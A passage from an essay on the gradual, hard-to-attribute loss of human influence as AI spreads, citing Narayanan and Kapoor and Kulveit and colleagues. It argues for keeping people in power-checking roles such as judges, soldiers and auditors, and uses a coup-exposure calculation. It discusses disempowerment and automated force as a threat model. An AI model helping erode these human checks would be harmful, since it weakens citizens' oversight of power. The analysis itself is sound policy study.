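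Slow change could still end badly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would also be difficult to regulate as a safety problem. When a self-driving car crashes, it is clear which company is responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that harms from social media have been much harder to attribute. A slow weakening of voters' influence would be even harder to attribute than those harms.

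People may also keep some jobs human because they prefer a human teacher or priest, even if AI does the work better, and such preferences could preserve a lot of employment. The important jobs for keeping control are those whose holders can stop an abuse of power, such as judges, soldiers, election officials and auditors. A country wouldn't need to keep many people in these jobs. If the law required 100 people to take part in any use of force at home, and each independently had a 1% chance of exposing a coup, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But those 100 people would make the army slower and more expensive, and a government that feared a fully automated rival would be tempted to do without them.
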